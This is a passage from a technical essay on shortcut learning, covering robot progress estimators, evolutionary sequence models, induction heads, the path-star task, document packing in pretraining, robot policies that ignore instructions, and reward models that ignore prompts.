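If the slicer takes frames in order and at even intervals, the correct answers form a regular countdown. For a 70-second clip that ends when the robot completes the task, the seconds left are 70, 60, 50 and so on down to 0. Each answer then depends only on the frame's position in the sequence and the clip's length, so the model can mostly ignore the pictures. A model that learned this countdown would predict steady progress even for a robot that had just dropped the object.

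Huang and colleagues therefore choose frames at irregular times and change their order. Half of the training sequences are in random order, and the others move mostly forward with some steps back. The researchers also block the connections that would let the model extrapolate its answer for one frame from its answers for others.

They tested the model on 976 videos of failed, mediocre and successful attempts from six datasets outside its training data. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the attempts correctly by quality and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to their quality. The full model averaged 0.704. Without shuffling, the score fell to 0.159, and with evenly spaced frames it fell to 0.207. Removing only the block on connections reduced the score to 0.611.

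Neither irregular spacing nor shuffling was enough alone, because the versions with only one of them scored low. Shuffling evenly spaced frames leaves the correct answers evenly spaced, which may be why it didn't prevent the shortcut. All versions received the test frames in their proper order, so an unfamiliar order doesn't explain the low scores of the model trained without shuffling. The effect varied across the six datasets, and on one of them evenly spaced frames reduced the score only from 0.800 to 0.667. The ranking is also an indirect measure of whether the model uses the pictures.

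### Ancestors and descendants

In evolutionary biology, the genetic sequences of an ancestor and its descendant form a natural training pair. The time between them is a natural covariate, but not all researchers give it to the model.

*VirusT5* (2024) treats the evolution of the coronavirus as a translation task. The model receives part of a parent virus's sequence and predicts the same part one generation later. The gap is always one generation, so the pairs contain no information about the effect of longer gaps. On average, the predictions matched 99.97% of the child's sequence. But a virus usually changes very little in one generation, so copying the parent would probably score nearly as well.

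Lu, Vermani and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Site-Independent Neural Evolution of Antibody Sequences*, do include time. During an immune response, cells mutate their antibody genes repeatedly, and those with better antibodies multiply. Biologists reconstruct this process as a family tree. Each branch connects a parent sequence x to a child sequence y, and its length t is the expected number of mutations per position. Lu and colleagues trained their model, CoSiNE, on about 2 million such pairs. For a sequence with L positions, the model gives the child the probability

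p(y | x, t) = ∏ exp(t Q(x)ₗ) [xₗ → yₗ], for l = 1 to L

Here Q(x)ₗ is a table of the rates at which the building block at position l changes into each of the others. A neural network calculates these rates from the whole parent sequence. Multiplying the table by t and taking the matrix exponential gives the probabilities of change after time t, and the brackets pick out the probability of changing from xₗ to yₗ. The disease that switches between two states follows the same kind of process.

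The forecast depends on t even though the network never receives it. At t = 0, the formula makes the child identical to the parent, and the probability of differences rises as t increases. The model could make time irrelevant only in extreme cases, for example by setting all the rates to zero. An ordinary network that receives t as one more input could learn to ignore it.

Lu and colleagues report that CoSiNE gave a higher likelihood than an earlier model to 62.3% of the test pairs, and that its advantage was larger on long branches. These results don't isolate CoSiNE's use of time, because the main experiments don't include a version with the branch lengths removed or shuffled. When the researchers used CoSiNE to rank antibody variants, changing t from 0.1 to 0.4 barely affected its accuracy, but its forecasts could still depend on time. The ranking compares the probability of each mutation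 with its probability under a model without natural selection. Both probabilities are roughly proportional to t when t is small, so t cancels out.

If branch lengths did help the model, that result would also need careful interpretation. Biologists normally estimate branch lengths from the sequences themselves, including the child's, so a long branch partly indicates that the child has many mutations, much as an early return to hospital can be a sign that a patient is unwell.

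Other models are neural networks that take time as an input. The University of California's *PEINT (Protein Evolution IN Time)* is a transformer that uses branch lengths to estimate probabilities. *Nested birth-death processes are competitive with neural networks as time-dependent models* compares classical models of evolution with networks given evolutionary time, including some with no built-in evolutionary constraints. Unconstrained networks could ignore the time and still be accurate overall, like the hospital model.

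### Position or content

Varying the distances in the training data can also affect which of two perfect rules a model learns. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a result of this kind for a simple copying task. Each sequence has this form:

ℓ₁ irrelevant tokens, trigger, answer, ℓ₂ irrelevant tokens, trigger, ?

The model has to fill the gap with the answer that followed the trigger the first time. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or other symbol) and copies what came next. It solves the task however far apart the two occurrences of the trigger are.

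In training, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are always equal. If both are ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, exactly in the middle. A model can therefore learn to copy the middle token without checking where the first trigger is. This positional rule has perfect accuracy in training but fails when ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ differ.

Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with length ℓ. Kawata and colleagues define the *max-sum ratio* as

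R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

The maximum and the sum are over all the lengths in the training data. If there is only one length, R = 1. With N possible triggers, R has two thresholds, both of order 1/N. The trained model copies correctly for all combinations of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that fit in its context if R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some of them if R is above the higher one.

This is because each length needs its own positional link. A link from position 9 to position 5 works for ℓ = 3 but not for ℓ = 4. In the simplified training that Kawata and colleagues analyse, the strength of the link for length ℓ is roughly proportional to q_ℓ/ℓ, so spreading the data over many lengths weakens every link. The induction head works for all lengths, so its strength is proportional to the sum of the q_ℓ/ℓ, divided by N because it has to learn each trigger separately. Training therefore favours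 the induction head when R is small compared with 1/N.

Six equally likely lengths give a ratio of 0.41 if they run from 1 to 6, 0.27 if they run from 3 to 8, and 0.19 if they run from 20 to 25. Longer sequences therefore help, as do more varied lengths, but longer sequences take more computation to process. Kawata and colleagues show that the mixture with a ratio of 1/N that needs the least computation uses lengths 1 to N in proportion to their length. With four triggers, 10% of the sequences would have length 1, 20% length 2, 30% length 3 and 40% length 4.

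The positional rule is still perfectly accurate in all these mixtures, so the trigger's identity adds no information to the rest of the sequence and the positions. Varying the lengths works by changing what gradient descent learns, whereas after switching from a fixed end to a fixed start, the model needs the elapsed time to reach a low loss.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained with one large gradient step for each of two sets of weights, on an input that already includes the previous token at every position. In experiments with the same simplified design, accuracy on sequences with unequal distances generally rose as the range of training lengths widened. High accuracy was harder to achieve with more triggers, as the theorem predicts. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed a similar but more gradual change.

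### When the input contains part of the answer

Language models train on examples made by cutting each text at every position, and the model predicts the next token from everything before the cut. When the text is a question followed by an answer, most of these inputs include the beginning of the correct answer. Giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training is called *teacher forcing*.

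Bachmann and Nagarajan's *path-star task* shows how this can make the question redundant. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several arms extending from one starting point. The question names the point at the end of one arm, and the model has to list that arm from the start. Suppose the question names point 2, and the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Once the input includes the answer up to 12, the model can find 6 by looking for a connection that starts at 12, and it can find 59 and 2 the same way. It needs the question only to choose 12 over the first points of the other arms.

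With D arms, the question therefore adds log D nats at one step and nothing at the others. For five arms of five points, that is 1.61 nats at one step, or an average of 0.32 per token. The question is still worth using, but *On the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) recounts Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that three language models never learned to use it and chose arms at random, even when there were only two. Bachmann and Nagarajan attributed this to the supplied answer tokens. With these tokens supplied, most steps teach the model only to look up a single connection, so almost nothing teaches it to trace an arm back from its end.

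Frydenlund tested part of this explanation by training a model to predict only the first point of the correct arm, which left no other part of the answer to give the model. All 11 runs failed at every size. So removing the easy steps is not enough, perhaps because predicting the first point alone gives the model no practice at the intermediate steps.

Memorisation was another obstacle, because each random graph appears only once in the dataset and so identifies its correct answer. Frydenlund therefore put each graph into the training batch twice, with questions about different arms. Each graph then had two correct answers, one for each question, as in mutually exclusive tasks. In an easier version of the task that lists each arm's connections together, this raised the share of successful runs from 36% to 91% with three arms and from 9% to 36% with five.

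*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* generated new graphs throughout training so that models had no opportunity to memorise them. Models still failed on the original task, even with only nine points. But several changes made the task learnable on small graphs, including hiding some of the supplied answer tokens, training on arms of different lengths, and naming any point on the arm in the question instead of always the last one.

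The last two changes replace a fixed distance with a varying one. They succeed even though the single-connection shortcut is still available, so removing it isn't necessary. The paper argues that all the successful changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem, such as tracing back one or two connections. The evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, and none of the methods kept working as the graphs grew. Supplied answer tokens also matter outside artificial tasks, for example in models that turn brain recordings into text.

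### Joining unrelated documents

Earlier text can also be useless because it is unrelated to what follows. During pretraining, a language model usually receives inputs of a fixed length. Many documents are shorter than that, so programmers fill the remaining space by joining documents in random order. An article about football may then follow a recipe and a court judgment. Neither helps predict the article, so I(Y; C | X) is zero when C is the earlier documents. This is crossing, because the slicer combines each document with earlier text regardless of content.

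*In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) joins related documents instead. For example, a report that the World Cup never awarded more than $10 million before 2022 helps a model predict the words "the highest so far" in a document about a $42 million prize. The method uses a retrieval model to find the ten most similar documents for each of 235 million web pages. It then looks for a path that moves between similar documents and visits every document once, and cuts this path into inputs of 8,192 tokens.

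They compared this with random order and with a simpler method that puts each document beside its nearest neighbours, which makes popular documents appear many times. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

| Test | Random order | Nearest neighbours, with repeats | Related, each document once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 32 examples in the prompt | 66.0 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
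| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, no documents | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Natural Questions, with documents | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA, no documents | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |

The last four rows are the most informative, and cover two collections of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When the models had to answer from memory, grouping related documents made no difference on one collection and slightly reduced the score on the other. When the prompt included relevant documents, the model trained on related text did better on both than the model trained on random order. Adding the documents slightly lowered the random-order model's score on TriviaQA. The advantage seems to come from using the context better, not from knowing more facts.

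Related text helps only if it isn't too repetitive. The nearest-neighbour method did worse than random order on most tests, which Shi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on documents that appear many times. They also found it crucial to remove near-duplicates. When the earlier text contains a near-copy of the next document, the model can predict that document very easily but probably learns little except to copy.

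### What denser slicing costs

A slicer can produce a large training set from a small number of records. Ten visits provide 45 pairs of an earlier and a later visit, so 1,000 patients yield 45,000 examples. But these examples are correlated. If a model's errors on any two slices of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then m slices contain as much evidence about its average error as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

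independent patients. With 45 slices and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two patients. Anyone who treats all 45,000 examples as independent will be far too confident about small differences between models.

Denser slicing also gives more weight to long records. A patient with 20 visits contributes 190 pairs, while one with 5 visits contributes 10. In the coma example, someone who is unconscious for 100 days contributes 25 times as many daily prefixes as someone who wakes after 4 days.

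More examples cut from familiar material may not help much. When Huang and colleagues added more recordings of the same robot tasks, the error on unseen tasks soon stopped falling, but it kept falling when they added new tasks.

Leakage is a more serious problem. If a programmer assigns slices to the training and test sets at random, almost every patient with many slices will appear in both. With a fixed end, a test slice then has the same target as several training slices from the same patient. A model that recognises patients and has memorised their final states will score almost perfectly, so the test won't expose the memorisation as it usually would. The programmer can avoid this by assigning each patient to one set before cutting the records. For evolutionary data, the unit to assign is a whole family tree.

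Slicing also changes how often each horizon occurs. Sampling uniformly from the 45 pairs in ten yearly visits yields 20% one-year gaps and about 2% nine-year gaps. In the example of the disease that switches state, a model that ignores time would then learn a 75% probability of "no change", compared with 69% if all nine horizons were equally common. The true probability after nine years is 57%, so oversampling short gaps makes the model's long-range forecasts worse. Choosing the horizon first, and then a pair of visits with that horizon, removes the imbalance.

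Even after that correction, the patients at different horizons aren't comparable. Only people with long records can supply nine-year pairs, which excludes those who died or moved away early. The elapsed time therefore partly indicates the kind of patient. A model may use elapsed time for that reason and pass a test for sensitivity to time while learning little about how any one patient changes.

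## Why do robot policies ignore instructions and reward models ignore prompts?

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. That person often sets up a scene, repeats one task in it many times and then moves on to another scene. If every picture of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the model can identify the task from the picture alone.

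Here the target is the action, the covariate is the instruction, and the remaining input is the image. The bound for duplication becomes

I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The right-hand side is zero if each scene has only one task, and it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if each scene has ten equally common tasks.

### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a policy could perform with images alone. It compared a standard VLA trained without instructions to the same model trained with them. Both benchmarks in the table are simulated. RoboCasa has 24 household tasks, and LIBERO has four sets of tasks.

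| Benchmark | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene goes with a single task. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The set has ten tasks, so a policy that picked one at random would succeed about 10% of the time. The actual success rate was almost exactly that.

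Individual RoboCasa tasks show large differences in both directions that don't appear in the averages. The policy without instructions did far worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%) but better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%). With 50 trials per task, some of the differences are due to chance.

These pilots are partial-input baselines. They show that the policy didn't need language for most of the tasks, which is a weaker finding than showing that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues' own results suggest that the standard policy did use language. It was one model trained on all four LIBERO sets together, and it could not have reached 97.4% on the Goal set otherwise. They also trained on two collections of real recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images.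 The policy without instructions almost never succeeded there, while the standard policy succeeded 55.2% of the time. Lian and colleagues treat the first result as evidence of a visual shortcut, but the gap also means that the instructions helped the standard policy a lot.

Changing the instruction at test time gives more direct evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) left familiar LIBERO Object scenes unchanged, asked for a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of the six public VLAs they tested went to where the scene's original task had always sent them. One of the three, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds on 96.8% of the original LIBERO tasks.

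*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

### Rewarding actions that fit the instruction

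Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, is an extra training objective. It compares the probability of an action with and without the instruction:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

where a is the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the data, this *log-likelihood ratio* is the conditional mutual information.

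Suppose that half the demonstrations in a kitchen put a bowl in the drawer and half put it on the stove. Given only the image, a reach towards the drawer has a probability of 0.5. If the instruction raises this to 0.95, the log ratio is log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits. In a kitchen where every demonstration used the drawer, the reach might have a probability of 0.95 with or without the instruction, and the log ratio would be zero.

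Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model. The component that generates movements receives only what these tokens contain. The model reads from left to right, so the queries can use both the image and the instruction if they come after both, but only the image if they come between the two. Training uses both orders. When the queries come before the instruction, training also rewards the model if the image and queries together make the instruction more probable than the image does alone. At test time, the robot uses only the order with the queries last.

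This implementation departs from the formula. In the second order, the queries depend only on the image, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. Each update also holds the second term of the ratio fixed. The ratio therefore only trains the model to predict the instruction from the image by way of the queries. That may well be useful, because it keeps the model's knowledge of language connected to the parts that control movement, but it doesn't measure how much the demonstrated action reveals about the instruction.

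LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the objective. But SimplerEnv has only four tasks, each with its own objects, and a policy can improve at them by moving more accurately, without following instructions any better. A test with a real robot arm measured the use of language more directly. The robot had to pick up a red block. Its training scenes had contained blocks of several colours, but it had never been trained to pick up a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and the standard policy in 2.

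Lian and colleagues also measured how well each trained model could predict the instruction from images of LIBERO Goal. The average loss was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the standard policy. They interpret the higher figure as healthy uncertainty about the task. But a model that assigned equal probability to ten possible instructions would have a loss of only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Losses this high mostly reflect that both models had become bad at predicting text, so they are a poor measure of H(instruction | image).

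### Where could the missing information come from?

If the image determines the instruction in every training scene, no objective can use the demonstrations to teach a policy how the instruction should affect its actions. Swapping "open the cabinet" and "pick up the bottle" throughout such a dataset would pair each instruction with the wrong scene, but the lowest possible action loss would stay the same.

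A policy that does follow a new instruction must therefore draw on something else, such as pretraining. The vision-language model has seen many captioned pictures of bottles and cabinets, so it can connect the words to the objects before it controls a robot. Lian and colleagues found that ordinary robot training damaged this knowledge so badly that the model answered even text-only questions with gibberish, whereas the LangForce model could still answer them. Much of LangForce's benefit may plausibly come from forgetting less.

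The other source is the ambiguity left in large robot datasets, which usually contain some scenes with more than one task. If one scene in twenty has two equally common tasks and the rest have one, the instruction adds an average of 0.05 bits of information about the task. Ordinary training may be slow to learn from such a small gain, and an objective that gives it extra weight could help. Lian and colleagues describe collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

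### Learning to move before learning to listen

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use Bayes' rule to divide the policy into two parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first part, the prior, is higher for movements that make sense in the scene. The second, the likelihood, is higher for movements that fit the instruction. Suppose the camera shows a mug and a bowl. The prior might be 0.7 for grasping the mug and 0.3 for grasping the bowl. If the likelihood of "pick up the bowl" is 0.05 for grasping the mug and 0.9 for grasping the bowl, the products are 0.035 and 0.27. Dividing each by their sum gives the policy a probability of about 89% of grasping the bowl.

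The BayesVLA system learns the prior first, then freezes it while learning the likelihood. It doesn't need to train a prior for approaching an object, because an existing model, AnyGrasp, can propose grasps for almost any scene. The language component only has to rank them.

Xu and colleagues motivate this design by noting that a demonstration may have hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. This imbalance isn't the same as low conditional entropy. LIBERO Goal also has many images per instruction, and the standard policy learned to follow its instructions because the scenes were ambiguous. The number of images per instruction may affect how quickly a policy learns language, but it doesn't determine whether language is useful.

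*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related method from several of the same researchers, keeps training the prior. It first trains the action expert, the component that generates movements, on images and actions without instructions, while the vision-language model is frozen. It then doubles the number of layers in the action expert, gives it access to the instructions and trains everything together.

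If the policy first learns the behaviour that ignores language, gradient starvation suggests that it will then learn little more, because it already predicts most movements from images. Xu and colleagues argue that starting with an untrained action expert is worse, because it sends large, noisy corrections back into the vision-language model and damages its understanding of language. An expert that already knows how to move makes smaller errors, and a larger share of them presumably concern which task to do.

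A comparison on simulated pick-and-place tasks supports the order of training, but not the whole explanation. Without a separate first stage, the same policy design succeeded with 56% of unfamiliar objects and 66% of unfamiliar containers. With the first stage, it reached 84% and 92%. Blocking the corrections to the vision-language model, without the first stage, gave 58% and 40%, so damage from noisy corrections can't be the only problem.

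The paper also compares policies on LIBERO-PRO, which has two altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. One moves the objects but keeps the instruction, and the other asks for a different object in the same scene. The table shows averages over the four sets of tasks. The baseline is π0.5, a widely used policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Policy | Objects moved | Different object requested | Overall |
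|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce did better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the instruction that it neglects what the camera shows.

APT's advantage over π0.5 shrank in another team's tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran both policies on three of the four sets, APT succeeded in 30.9% of trials with a different request and π0.5 in 29.6%. With moved objects, APT succeeded in 18.8% and π0.5 in 31.7%. The two teams' figures for π0.5 with a different request differ so much (about 1% and 30%) that differences in set-up must matter a great deal, so neither team's ranking is reliable on its own.

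### Decoys in front of the camera

*Perturbot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) changes the training images instead. Many robots have a wrist camera, and as the operator reaches for an object, that object fills the camera's view. A policy can therefore learn to grasp whatever looks largest in that view, and holding a different object near the camera will then divert the policy from the object named in the instruction.

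They describe such cases with the formula

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

where d is the decision, e the evidence that should determine it, s the misleading cue, and R the information about the decision that the cue duplicates. The evidence becomes worthless in two situations. In one, the cue duplicates all of it, as in the wrist view. In the other, the decision never varies. In successful demonstrations, for example, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper, so a policy may lift even when it has grasped nothing. A programmer can fix the first by editing images. The second requires recordings in which the robot does something else, since no edit can show the policy a correction that nobody made.

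To reduce R, Liu and colleagues insert pictures of other objects into the wrist view, away from the gripper's path. The recorded movement remains correct, so nobody has to collect new demonstrations. They also write more detailed instructions and add recordings of random movements and failed attempts, with new labels for what the robot actually did.

They tested the policies on a real robot with 50 arrangements of objects and containers. Decoys alone raised success from 42% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few cases. But the decoys also reduced the share of trials in which a distractor diverted the arm from 68% to 36%. All three changes together raised success to 84%. Placing decoys anywhere in the picture, including in the gripper's path, reduced success to 40%, because the recorded movement was then sometimes wrong.

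Liu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the number of training steps fixed. "Diverted" is the share of separate trials in which the arm went for a distractor.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary training | Diverted, ordinary training | Success, Perturbot | Diverted, Perturbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 48% | 38% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 66% | 28% |
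| 500 | 42% | 68% | 84% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 96% | 14% |

With ordinary training, eight times as many demonstrations made the robot more successful but hardly less distractible. New demonstrations of the same kind contain the same correlation, so training on them does little to reduce the policy's reliance on it.

Removing the wrist camera reduced diversions further, to 12%, but success fell to 26%. A policy can therefore do well on a distraction test because it lacks an input it needs. When the researchers asked for the object that had been the distractor, the Perturbot policy picked it 90% of the time, while the policy without a wrist camera picked it only 48% of the time.

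### More variety can make the instruction less useful

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing and colleagues call this *fragmentation*. They consider two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, with task and viewpoint independent inside each. A normalised measure of the mutual information between task and viewpoint is then

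2 I(task; viewpoint) / [H(task) + H(viewpoint)] = 4 / (4 + D)

where D adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each sub-dataset. More variety increases D and lowers the measure.

Variety in viewpoints and variety in tasks lower the measure equally, but they have different effects on how useful the instruction is. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, the measure is 1. Four equally common viewpoints in each would reduce it to 0.5, although every viewpoint would still reveal the task without the instruction. The measure would also be 0.5 with one viewpoint and four equally common tasks in each, but then the viewpoint would leave 2 bits of uncertainty about the task that only the instruction could remove. In simulated experiments, Xing and colleagues found that both kinds of variety reduced shortcuts. Where a viewpoint still reveals the task, variety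 in viewpoints must help in some other way, perhaps by making the shortcut harder to learn.

Increasing variety did harm when it introduced a new correlation. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. If ten tasks are divided equally between two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint leaves five possible tasks, so the instruction adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information. When each task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint already identifies the task, so the instruction adds no information.

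An experiment with a real robot arm shows that a little new data may be enough to stop a policy from ignoring instructions. The researchers trained a policy called π0 on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When they asked for either object with the viewpoints swapped, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often performed the task that had been paired with that viewpoint in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75%, and the policy stopped using the viewpoint to choose its task.

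With the new demonstrations, each viewpoint appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them. These demonstrations didn't include the combinations in the test. Generating artificial images of the original demonstrations from the opposite viewpoint also helped, but less, with a 55% success rate.

### When the instruction overrides the image

A policy can also rely on the instruction and ignore the image. In the LIBERO Object demonstrations, each object is in its usual place, so the policy can work out where to go from the words "pick up the milk", even though it should get that information from the camera.

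Zhang and colleagues showed this by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the six VLAs closed their grippers almost exclusively at the old location, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

In this test, a policy that follows the instruction and one that repeats whatever the scene suggests both go to the old location. Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene distinguishes them. As described earlier, three of the policies then went to the place for the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, so they responded to the changed instruction, but by recalling a location.

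The researchers then examined whether π0.5 had failed to find the object or had found it and gone elsewhere. A transformer's attention weights indicate which parts of the input each token draws on. In π0.5, when an object moved, the attention from its name in the instruction shifted to the correct part of the picture, but in π0 it didn't.

Attention alone doesn't prove that the information affects the movement, so they also blocked two routes from the instruction to the action in π0.5. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have already attended to it. Under a stricter criterion, the unmodified policy's gripper first closed on the moved object 29 times out of 200. That count fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route.

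The same sentence therefore drew the arm towards the object through the image and towards the usual place through the direct route. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. The demonstrations had never put the two routes in conflict, so ordinary tests couldn't reveal the problem.

π0.5 generates each movement by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it in a direction v that the network predicts. Zhang and colleagues replace v with

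v + 5 v_image − v_direct

where v_image is the change in v when they block the main-camera image from reading the object names, and v_direct is the change when they block the direct route. This strengthens the first effect and removes the second without any further training. On moved objects in the LIBERO Object set, the policy reached the right object in 52.6% of trials instead of 22.0%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the policy had apparently not learned to connect with the right bottle.

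Strengthening the whole instruction works less well. An earlier method, CAG, compares the predictions with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, which amplifies both routes. It reduced success on the original tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the alphabet soup and the butter swapped places, the robot reached the soup in 5 of 50 trials with CAG, compared with 21 without it, and usually went for the butter in the soup's old place.

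This may also explain why LangForce did badly when objects moved. A policy can satisfy an objective that rewards a link between instruction and action either by finding the object or by going to a memorized location. It will need both inputs only if the demonstrations include several tasks in each scene and several locations for each object.

### Prompts that cancel out of a reward

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a *reward model*, which scores how good a response is. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and train the reward model to predict that preference. They can then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The target is the preference, the covariate is the prompt, and the remaining input is the pair of responses.

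Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, use the standard training loss, which comes from the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If r(c, a) is the score of response a to prompt c, then

P(a preferred to b | c) = exp r(c, a) / [exp r(c, a) + exp r(c, b)] = σ(r(c, a) − r(c, b))

where σ is the same function as in the calculation of gradient starvation. To see what role the prompt plays, we can split the score into three parts:

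r(c, a) = g(c) + h(a) + k(c, a)

The first part depends only on the prompt, the second only on the response, and the third on how well they fit together. Subtracting the scores of the two responses gives

r(c, a) − r(c, b) = h(a) − h(b) + k(c, a) − k(c, b)

The prompt-only term g(c) cancels, so scores of 3 and 1 imply the same 88% preference for the first response as scores of 103 and 101. Training therefore leaves g(c) undetermined. This is harmless as long as developers compare responses to the same prompt, but they can't tell from a score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another which response is better.

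The harmful case is a reward model in which k is close to zero, so that it ranks responses by their own features whatever the prompt. Suppose one response explains photosynthesis in simple words and another explains it in technical detail. A child's question should favour the first and a biology student's the second. Now consider a model with these scores:

| Prompt | Simple response | Technical response |
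|---|---|---|
| From a child | 5 | 7 |
| From a biology student | 1 | 3 |

The technical response scores 2 points higher with both prompts, so the prompt has no effect on the preference. The model appears to react to the prompt because both scores fall by 4 when it changes. To find out whether a reward model uses the prompt, a tester has to keep the same two responses, swap the prompt and check whether the difference between their scores changes.

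Preference data can easily produce a reward model that ignores the prompt, because each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The responses often reveal most of what the prompt asked, and the pair may identify the training example, so a model can predict the preference without reading the prompt. If people usually choose the longer and better organised response, a score h(a) that depends only on the response is enough to predict the preference for most pairs.

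A reward model is sometimes right to predict preferences from the responses alone. If one response says that Paris is the capital of France and the other says that Lyon is, the first is more accurate whatever the prompt.

### One set of responses, four prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark for reward models that is analogous to LIBERO Goal for robots. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, and each prompt has a different correct response. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, so the correct response is short and formal. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, so the correct response is casual and much longer.

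A model that ignores the prompt always ranks the four responses in the same order. Its top-ranked response is the best one for one prompt in four, so it scores exactly 25% at picking the best response. It orders any two responses correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other, so it scores 50% on pairs. These scores serve as a baseline for ignoring the prompt, so there is no need to train a separate model for one.

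Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups, mostly with small models. "Ranks all four" means that a language model receives all the responses at once and puts them in order.

| Reward model | Right on pairs | Picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained to give scores | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, trained to give scores | 62.68% | 39.26% |
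| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, a chatbot used as a judge | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Ignoring the prompt | 50% | 25% |

The best models clearly use the prompt, but they choose the wrong response about half the time. The Tulu chatbot is close to the baseline. It was trained with DPO, which learns from preferences directly, and developers can recover a score from the probabilities the chatbot gives to responses. A reward model of the same size and family did better than Tulu, so the way a model learns from preferences appears to matter.

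Size made less difference. The largest model in the table did about as well as the best small one, despite having almost 30 times as many weights. Its rankings were also less stable. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt twice without changing its meaning, the large model gave the same ranking for all three versions in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the small one. But stability isn't evidence that a model understands the prompt, because a model that ignored the prompt entirely would be perfectly stable.

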